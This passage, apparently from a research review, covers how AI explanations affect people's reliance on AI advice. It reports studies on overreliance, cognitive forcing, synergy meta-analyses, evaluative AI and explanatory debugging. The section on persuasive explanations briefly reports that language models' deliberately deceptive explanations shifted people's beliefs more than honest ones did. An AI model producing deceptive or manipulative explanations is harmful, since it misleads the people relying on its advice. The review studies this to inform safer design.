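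This is the best result for explanations in the three experiments, but it comes from 20 people who each saw four wrong answers. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so we don't know how well the students would have done alone. Cohen and colleagues also give identical test results for recovery and accuracy, which is unlikely unless someone copied one of them by accident. Separate comparisons between the groups support the accuracy result, so it is more secure than the recovery result.

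The experiments don't show why explanations helped with logic questions but not with puzzles, because almost everything differed between the two tasks, including the AI model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also less useful for the LSAT, because ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a probability close to 100%.

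The prompt's wording may matter too. ChatGPT-5 was told to write a sentence or two about each of the four options, and the students saw its output unedited, so they could probably compare the case for the AI's choice with the case for the others. This is similar to the arguments for and against that worked best in the study by Palod and colleagues.

### Making a wrong answer cheap to spot

The effort needed to check advice may also account for these results. Vasconcelos and colleagues, and Fok and Weld in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), make similar arguments. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it lets people spot a wrong answer with less effort than solving the problem themselves. Otherwise, people have little reason to use it for checking, and may take its mere presence as a sign that the advice is good.

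We can put this in a simple formula. Suppose a check takes *c* minutes and, when the advice is wrong, leads to the correct decision with probability *q*. Suppose also that the doctor would spend up to *v* minutes to avoid one wrong decision. The check is worth her time if:

(1 − *p*) · *q* · *v* > *c*

Suppose the hospital's adviser is wrong about 20 patients in 100, a check corrects half of its mistakes, and the doctor would spend an hour to avoid one mistake. The left side is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes, so she would not reassess every patient from scratch if that took 15 minutes per patient. But if the explanation mentions low blood pressure and raised lactate, she can spend two minutes looking up when the laboratory tested the blood sample. She would have nothing to look up if the explanation mentioned only "a high overall risk".

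Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile. For example, Raees and Papangelis note that people have more reason to check an AI's work on an email to their boss than its classification of a tweet's mood. A more accurate adviser makes checking less worthwhile. If it were wrong about only 2 patients in 100, the left side of the formula would fall to 36 seconds, and even the two-minute check would no longer seem worth it. The remaining mistakes would then be more likely to go unnoticed.

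Some evidence supports the idea that people need something they can verify. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations of language models' answers generally made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while verifiable sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones.

The account also fits the contrast between logic questions and visual puzzles, but Cohen and colleagues did not measure how much effort the students spent on checking. An easy check also helps only if it can reveal the mistake. If someone has entered another patient's heart disease in this patient's record, the doctor can confirm in seconds that the record contains heart disease, but she will still be wrong about the patient.

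### Making people decide before they see the advice

Designers can also try to change how much effort people put in. One way is cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface so that people have to think about a case before they can accept the advice. The interface might ask for their own decision first, delay the advice, or show it only on request.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing, in which the interface prompts people to review a suggestion deliberately, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to the summary in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people often deferred to an AI's suggestions, even wrong ones, unless the interface used cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis also list it among the few methods that improved reliance in the studies they reviewed, whereas explanations based on examples or features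 had no clear effect.

Requiring people to record their own decisions takes effort, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. If a doctor sees 40 patients in a shift and spends three extra minutes on each to record her own decision, she spends two extra hours. A hospital might therefore require this only for the kinds of patients about whom the AI adviser is often wrong.

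Recent medical evidence supports asking people for their own decision first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Clinicians performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. People also relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before making their own assessment.

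However, deciding first is not enough to make an explanation useful. Students in Cohen and colleagues' first experiment committed to an answer before seeing the explanations, but the explanations did not make them more accurate.

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made their own decision before they saw the advice, because researchers need a first decision to calculate measures like relative AI reliance. Deciding first is a mild form of cognitive forcing, so a hospital system that shows its recommendation as soon as the doctor opens the record may produce more overreliance than these experiments suggest.

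### Persuasive, deceptive and mistaken explanations

Language models can make the same recommendation sound more or less convincing. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether this affects decisions. They asked 320 people to judge either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some participants got no explanation, while others got one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each whether it was correct.

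Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and the evidence for the same effect was weaker with somewhat persuasive explanations. With extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, the effect weakened and people took longer to decide. Perhaps the participants found these explanations suspicious.

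Since the AI was right most of the time, following it more often should have raised accuracy, but it didn't. In an exploratory analysis of why, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions had increased at least as much as reliance on right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This finding needs confirmation, but it suggests that designers can't avoid the problem just by asking for neutral wording.

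These explanations were at least arguments for what the AI had actually predicted, but a system could also write explanations meant to deceive. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, who found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. That study measured beliefs, so it doesn't show how often a doctor would act on a deceptive explanation. But it is a reason not to judge an explanation's quality by how persuasive it is.

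An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Suppose the adviser rightly recommends admitting a 70-year-old with heart disease, but gives the unfaithful explanation from the first section, which combined heart disease with low blood pressure. A doctor who sees that this is not a good reason might reject the recommendation. If the doctor believes the explanation, they would admit the patient, but might apply the false rule to a 50-year-old the next day, when the adviser is unavailable.

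Raees and Papangelis describe how Morrison and colleagues extended the usual measures of reliance to cover such mismatches. In *Don't be fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues use the term "misinformation effect" for the lasting harm when people learn faulty reasoning from a wrong explanation that came with correct advice. The accounting identity does not measure this harm, because the first patient's admission counts as a success. To detect it, researchers have to test people again later, without the AI.

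### Splitting advice by data source

An AI adviser may combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and laboratory results. If the two support different conclusions, it seems useful to show the doctor that they conflict.

Mishra and colleagues tested this with used cars. They asked 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars, but were not professional dealers, whether each car's asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave overall advice based on photos and technical specifications, and it was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the model's conclusions from the photos alone and from the specifications alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

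| Shown with the overall advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Separate assessments, each explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rises down the table, but people caught wrong advice least often in the last row. Between the first row and the last, people became 9.6 percentage points more likely to follow right advice and 8.4 points more likely to follow wrong advice, which is close to the uniform increase described earlier. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points mainly because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

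Taken together, the groups with explanations followed right advice significantly more often than those without (74.6% compared with 69.9%). They overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% compared with 40.0%), but this difference could be due to chance. The separate assessments caused a larger drop in the share of wrong advice that people overrode, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

The harm came from cases in which the two assessments agreed. Showing both assessments in those cases raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants apparently took agreement as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share a mistake.

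When the assessments disagreed, showing the disagreement changed almost nothing. Participants may not have known how to interpret it, because the interface did not indicate whether disagreement meant the advice was less reliable, and they got no feedback from which to learn this. In a real hospital system, disagreement might well be a sign of error. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they disagree and explaining the conflict, but they have not tested this.

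### Linking claims to evidence

The account based on the effort of checking suggests a different design, in which each claim comes with the evidence needed to check it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, a system that does this for answers about scientific papers. It uses a language model to break both the answer and the papers into separate claims, then matches them. The interface marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

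In the test, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary source citations for the other.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
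| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail significantly reduced trust but had no significant effect on reliance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that participants may have spent their limited time learning the new interface. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. They could use the matched claims to see where to look, but acting on a doubt still took a lot of work because they had to read technical papers outside their field and rewrite the text themselves.

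The reliance score measures how little of the draft people changed. It does not show whether they removed mistakes, and people are right to rely on the draft where it is correct. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people make better edits without changing the score. The researchers also excluded 12 of the original 38 participants, some because of technical delays and others because they had rushed through the tasks or typed gibberish.

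### Showing reliability on similar past cases

None of the designs so far shows the doctor how likely this particular recommendation is to be wrong. An overall accuracy figure doesn't either, because it is the same for every patient.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment with 272 people that compared five ways of reporting an AI's performance. Reporting the AI's overall accuracy did not improve people's decisions, but reporting its record on past cases similar to the current one did, and it helped most when the AI was wrong but confident.

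The earlier example of spoiled blood samples shows why this might work. The hospital's adviser was right 90% of the time overall, but only 50% when the sample had stood too long. A doctor who sees "90%" beside every recommendation can't tell which ones to question. If she sees "50%" beside the recommendations that involve old samples, she knows to spend her time on those. The adviser's own confidence might be just as high for those patients, because it can't detect that the lactate reading is false.

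The hospital would have to decide which past patients count as similar. A definition that is too broad would produce a figure close to the overall accuracy, and one that is too narrow might leave only three or four patients, so the figure would mean very little. The hospital would also need to know which past recommendations had been wrong, which its records often don't show.

Participants made better decisions with this information but did not report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues conclude that people learn when to rely on a system more from exposure to it than from explanation. Exposure may not be enough, however. *Doctors vs. algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians generally trusted an AI's classification of patients and struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted it. In the second experiment, they failed to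 notice that a treatment did not work. If a system calculates its own record on similar cases, doctors at least do not have to notice the pattern themselves.

### How trust differs from reliance in practice

Trust questionnaires are easier to run than experiments with known right and wrong advice, so much of the evidence for explanations consists of ratings.

Explanations may strongly affect these ratings. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imaginary AI systems whose descriptions varied in eight ways. Explainability had an estimated effect on trust of 0.63, compared with 0.10 for stated accuracy, 0.71 for interface familiarity and 0.64 for colleagues' agreement with the system.

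The professionals only read descriptions of the systems. They saw no explanations and made no decisions about patients, so the study did not test what they would do with wrong advice. If describing a system as explainable is enough to make people trust it, a hospital could buy a less accurate system because its staff found it more reassuring.

Other studies have found smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), written explanations of charts raised 128 participants' ratings of trust from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5 and of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96. But in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, health workers reported less trust when the AI showed how much each feature had contributed (4.62) than when they used the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat (4.95). They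 were more accurate with the AI, so their trust ratings would have been a poor basis for choosing between the two tools.

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians who trusted AI more were consistently more likely to accept its recommendations. But they often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and their performance dropped substantially when the AI was wrong. Explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but they sometimes led clinicians to accept wrong advice.

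According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every kind of explanation can change how much weight clinicians give to an AI's advice without necessarily helping them judge whether it is correct. Experience seems to offer some protection. In research the paper describes, explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Most studies of reliance can't show this difference, because 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review used people without relevant expertise.

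Asking experts how an explanation affected them would not be a reliable test either. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) with radiologists. The radiologists were more accurate and more willing to take the AI's advice when explanations pointed to features of the image in front of them than when explanations were based on typical examples. They were largely unaware that the format had influenced them.

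## Whether explained advice improves joint decisions

The doctor in the previous section who decided 100 cases twice was correct in 72 on her own and in 81 after seeing the AI's advice. The AI alone was correct in 80. Her gain of nine cases is augmentation, which means a person does better with AI than alone. Synergy means the pair does better than either does alone, and here it amounts to one case.

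A hospital may accept augmentation if a doctor has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons. But if a pair does worse than its better member, that member would make fewer mistakes alone, at least on the outcomes the researchers measured.

### Two meta-analyses of people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI, extract the figures and update the analysis as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers.

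Both analyses measure the difference between two groups with Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, with a correction for small samples. A positive *g* means that the pair did better:

| Pair compared with | 2024 (95% interval) | 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
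| Better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The two analyses have almost no experiments in common, yet both found augmentation on average and neither found synergy.

The 2026 estimate for synergy comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20, still clearly below zero. The estimate for augmentation may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The agents may also have made mistakes. An AI model from another developer agreed with 83% of their decisions about which full papers to include and found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers.

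The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations. In the 2026 analysis, augmentation was greater in experiments where the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002), but the researchers report no such link with synergy.

This link does not show that the explanations caused the improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and because the features overlap. For example, systems that give explanations may also be more capable. Even if explanations did help, they may have done so by making people follow a stronger AI more often, which would increase augmentation without producing synergy.

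### Why synergy is hard to achieve

If the AI is the stronger partner, a person can improve on it only by overriding it selectively. Let *p* again be the adviser's accuracy, *a* agreement with its right recommendations and *r* recovery from its wrong ones. The pair beats the adviser only if:

(1 − *p*) · *r* > *p* · (1 − *a*)

For synergy, the number of bad recommendations the doctor corrects has to exceed the number of good ones she rejects. Suppose she rejects 10% of the good ones. If the adviser is right about 80 patients in 100, she rejects eight good recommendations, so she has to correct at least nine of the 20 bad ones. If it is right about 95, she rejects 9.5 good recommendations on average and there are only five bad ones to correct, so synergy is impossible.

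A doctor who makes the same mistakes as an AI adviser cannot correct them, however carefully she reads its explanations. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) therefore distinguishes the value of an AI's advice by itself from the joint value of the advice and what the person knows, which is what matters for assistance.

The 2024 analysis fits this reasoning. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at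 judging when to trust the AI.

Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having both make the whole decision. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the task showed more synergy (*p* = 0.031), although this result is also exploratory. At the hospital, the adviser might estimate the risk of death while the doctor finds out whether anyone can look after the patient at home.

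### A test with evenly matched partners

Several studies before 2020 reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined eight of them in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and pointed out that in every one, the AI would have done better alone. People in such studies could improve just by deferring to the AI more often, so the studies were a poor test of whether explanations help people spot its mistakes.

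Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered LSAT questions, with about 100 people in each condition. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence.

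For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The LSAT explanations had this effect even though they were written by a person, who wrote a supporting argument for every option, so even the wrong answers came with plausible explanations.

The researchers also tried an adaptive design, which explained the AI's second choice as well as its first when the AI was unsure. People became less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They may have doubted the AI's answer without knowing the right one.

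### What an explanation can add for an ideal reasoner

There is a theoretical reason to expect little from many explanations. Imagine an ideal reasoner who sees all the facts *x* about a patient and the adviser's recommendation *ŷ*. She knows how often each combination of these goes with each outcome, and always makes the best decision. The explanation *z* is computed from *x* and *ŷ*, so it contains nothing that she does not already have. If *R* is the best result she can expect on average, then:

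*R*(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *R*(*x*, *ŷ*)

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove this and conclude that explanations of this kind can help only people who reason less well than an ideal reasoner. Even the recommendation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who sees every fact the adviser used.

Real doctors miss facts and do not know all the statistics. An explanation can help by giving them information they lack, such as a reading that goes straight from a monitor to the AI adviser, or the outcomes of thousands of similar patients. It can also save them effort, for example by pointing to the two facts that matter in a 40-page record.

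Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose that, before testing an explanation, researchers estimate how much anyone could gain from the available facts and how much of that information people already use. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, they found that the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, so the lack of improvement was predictable.

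In an experiment by Lai and Tan, which was later reanalysed, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, a task at which they were poor and the AI was good. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Because random highlights contain no information about the review, much of the improvement probably came from people accepting the AI's answer more often.

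Explanations can help more if designers aim them at information people have missed. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 421 people to estimate house prices, then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers had disguised two facts about each house, such as the quality of its materials, by giving them meaningless names and scales, but the AI could still use them.

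The prediction alone reduced people's average error by 6.0 percentage points, and adding ordinary SHAP scores made almost no difference (5.9). The reduction was 6.9 points when the explanation also highlighted the facts that gave the AI information people had not used. With a second AI that never saw the disguised facts, the same kind of explanation reduced error by only 5.3 points. Because the researchers built the task so that the AI had something to add, the result does not show how often highlighting would help in practice.

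### Measuring what a pair could have achieved

The same reasoning provides a benchmark for real decisions. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) consider a choice between a person's own answer and an AI's. The baseline is the accuracy of the person or the AI, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the accuracy of an ideal reasoner who sees the facts and both answers, and knows how reliable the person and the AI are in each kind of case.

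The doctor and adviser from the start of this section agreed about 68 patients and were both right about 60 of them. They disagreed about the other 32. Suppose that those disagreements looked like this:

| Blood sample | Disagreements | Adviser right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood too long | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Fresh | 20 | 18 | 2 |

An ideal reasoner would side with the doctor when the sample was old and with the adviser when it was fresh. She would be right about 28 of the 32 patients, which would bring her total to 88. The baseline is 80, so the pair could gain eight patients. The real doctor was right about 81, a gain of one.

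Guo and colleagues divide the remaining seven into two kinds of loss. The real doctor sided with the adviser in 15 disagreements, and the ideal reasoner did so in 20. If the ideal reasoner could side with it only 15 times, she would do so only for fresh samples and would be right about 84 patients on average. The drop from 88 to 84 is reliance loss, which comes from siding with the adviser too rarely or too often. The drop from 84 to 81 is discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it about the wrong patients. Encouraging the doctor to trust the adviser more could recover the reliance loss but not the discrimination loss.

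In Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task, people relied on the AI too much, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people tell when the AI is likely to be right, rather than only describe how it decides. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no explanation could have produced much synergy.

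The benchmark depends on estimates of how reliable each partner is. When every case is a different text or image, researchers have to group similar cases to make these estimates. If the groups are too small, the ideal reasoner effectively memorises the answers and the benchmark is too high.

### Replacing the recommendation with evidence

Some researchers think the recommendation itself is the problem. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two imaginary friends who both have good judgement. Bluster tells you what to do and defends it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most AI advisers fix people's attention on one option, as Bluster does, and that they should be more like Prudence. Even an answer to "Why not B?" usually defends the original recommendation.

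Under this proposal, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the system may narrow down the options, but the person chooses which to examine. If the doctor were considering sending the invented patient home, the system would list all four risk factors as evidence against discharge, along with anything in the record that supported it. Miller cites a study in which trainee anaesthetists who formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it did best, ahead of both those who fixated on one idea and those who kept an open mind about all of them.

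Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using "weight of evidence". For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*, this is:

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) ÷ *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

Suppose 60% of patients who need a bed have raised lactate, compared with 15% of those who don't. The ratio is 4, so raised lactate quadruples the odds that a patient needs a bed. Taking logarithms of such ratios lets the software add up the evidence from different facts. But the simple model in the study treats the facts as independent, so it would count low blood pressure and raised lactate as separate evidence even if one usually accompanied the other.

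The researchers asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was right about six of them. The Brier score in the table measures the squared gap between people's stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better:

| Shown | Same answer as AI when it was right | Same answer as AI when it was wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and evidence for it | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.29 |
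| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.30 |
| Evidence about every option, no recommendation | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence about every option made the best judgements and took no longer. People did badly when they saw only the evidence for a recommendation and not the recommendation itself, perhaps because they could not tell what the evidence was meant to support.

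Evidence can also mislead people as much as a recommendation can. In a smaller follow-up study, the evidence for one house strongly favoured a medium price when the right answer was high, and everyone who saw the evidence about every option chose medium.

### What withholding a recommendation can cost

In Le and colleagues' experiment, some people saw the AI's recommendations, and others saw evidence about every option but no recommendation. The second group agreed with the AI 6.6 percentage points less often when it was right and 20.6 points less often when it was wrong. This trade-off was worthwhile because the AI was wrong half the time.

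If the same rates held for an AI with accuracy *p*, withholding its recommendation would lose 6.6*p* points of accuracy from cases where the AI was right. It would gain at most 20.6(1 − *p*) points from cases where the AI was wrong, since some people who avoid its wrong answer choose another wrong one. The loss would exceed the gain if the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. At 90%, people would lose at least 3.9 points overall. These figures are only a rough guide, because the rates would probably change with a better AI, but they show why a design that improves decisions with a poor AI may worsen them as the AI gets better.

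Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for some purposes, such as making decisions on a large scale. Miller's proposal is meant for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, when people have time to explore. Miller also acknowledges that people might ignore evidence just as they often ignore explanations.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants estimated the probability that each of four people had an above-average income, based on 20 facts about each person. One group received no recommendation but could click to see evidence for and against. This group did not make significantly better estimates and engaged only superficially with the evidence. Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence by default, which may partly explain why their participants used it more.

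People may also decide differently even when their accuracy is similar. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that the theme was present. This shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored evidence without a recommendation needed about the same amount as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people shown only a recommendation.

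The researchers measured this threshold with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the proportion of real themes that someone detects and *F* the proportion of absent ones that they wrongly report. The function *Z* converts each proportion into a position on a bell curve:

- Sensitivity: *d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)
- Threshold: *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

For example, suppose one doctor admits 84% of the patients who need a bed and 16% of those who don't, while another admits 93% and 31%. Both have a sensitivity of about 2, so they are about equally good at telling the patients apart. But the second doctor has a lower threshold for admitting patients and will give more beds to people who don't need them.

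The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", is not always a change for the worse. Without AI, people were very reluctant to report a theme, so the recommendations moved them closer to a neutral threshold. In a hospital, the better threshold would depend on how much worse it is to send home someone who needs a bed than to admit someone who doesn't.

### Turning explanations into questions

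Designers can also rephrase an explanation as a question. The hospital's system might ask, "If the lactate reading were wrong, would this patient still need a bed?" instead of stating that age and heart disease are sufficient for admission.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. People detected flawed statements better when the AI asked them a relevant question than when it explained its answer or gave no feedback.

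However, the AI in this experiment was always correct, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice a question based on a mistake. A leading question from a faulty adviser could mislead a doctor just as a faulty explanation could, and she might be less suspicious because the conclusion would feel like her own.

### Trials and interviews with clinicians

Most of the experiments above used members of the public, who had little at stake beyond a small payment. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. They deliberately biased some of the AI models. One, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that influenced the model.

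Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and the advice changed this as follows:

| AI model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice. So a hospital could not assume that its doctors, when shown a highlighted X-ray, would notice that a model was using a patient's age as a shortcut.

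Newer trials have used language models, which can discuss a case with the doctor. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases that required decisions about treatment and care. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. The trial did not vary whether doctors received explanations, so it cannot show what effect explanations had. The August 2026 study described in the previous section did make that comparison, and clinicians did best when the advice came without explanations.

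Clinicians may also want different information from what developers provide. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures, while the clinicians were more interested in how to use the system's output in their ordinary work. What the clinicians needed to know depended on their role and the situation.

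The clinicians also valued new insights that fitted the context, as one would expect from the decision-theoretic argument, since an explanation that repeats what a doctor already knows can at most save her time. The interviews were too few to show how common these views are. The clinicians also said they had limited legal and organisational support for responding when a system was uncertain or wrong, a problem that better explanations alone would not solve.

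## Using explanations to find and correct errors

A doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation helps one patient, but the adviser will make the same mistake about the next one. Error repair means changing the system so that it stops making the mistake. It takes four steps: notice a wrong output, locate its cause, change the system, and check that the change worked without doing new damage. Each form of explanation can help with all four:

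| Step | Summary of reasoning | Consequence explanation | Selected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reveals a bad reason, even behind a right answer | Reveals a forecast that the doctor knows is wrong | Reveal wrong decisions, if the selection includes any |
| Locate | Identifies the facts or rule responsible | Separates a wrong prediction from a wrong penalty | Narrow down which patients the fault affects |
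| Change | Gives people something to edit or mark as irrelevant | Shows which prediction or penalty to adjust | Supply new training examples |
| Check | Shows whether the bad reason has gone | Shows whether other forecasts have moved | Show which other decisions have changed |

A bad reason for correct advice can reveal a fault before the fault causes harm. For example, an AI adviser might rightly recommend admitting a very ill patient, but only because she arrived at night.

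### Explanatory debugging

In explanatory debugging, the system shows people the reasons for its predictions and they correct those reasons directly. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015) with EluciDebug, a program that looked like an email inbox and sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. It had only ten labelled messages to learn from, and the other 1,185 were unlabelled. It sorted them using naive Bayes, which combines the size of each folder with how often each word appears there.

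The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the sorting as accurate as possible. For each message, 40 people saw the words behind the prediction, with the most influential words in the largest type, and a chart of the folder sizes. They also saw a list of every word the program used, and could add or remove words. They could drag a bar to make a word count more towards one sport, which had the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word to that sport's folder. Arrows marked what changed after each edit, and an undo button reversed the edit. The other 37 people saw no explanations and could only sort messages by hand.

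The accuracy figures in the table are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if the program finds most of the messages on a topic and includes few that are not on it.

| Measure | Explanations and editing | Sorting by hand only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled per person | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy of the program people used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy after retraining on every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
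| Understanding of the program (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who could edit the reasons built a better program with far fewer labels. But the program used only ten words unless someone added more. When the researchers later retrained it on every word in the labelled messages, the group without explanations had the better program, because they had supplied almost four times as many labels. Editing reasons is therefore most useful when labels are scarce.

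The result for understanding is weaker than it looks, because the explanation group could see a chart of important words during the test and the other group could not. Most people in both groups also failed every question about the effect of folder size, although the explanation group had seen it charted beside every prediction.

EluciDebug also had an advantage that most AI advisers lack, because the words and bars that people edited were part of the model itself. Editing the explanation therefore changed the model directly. An explanation of a neural network is often a separate, simpler model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that the software would then have to translate the user's changes back into the original model.

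### Penalising the wrong reasons

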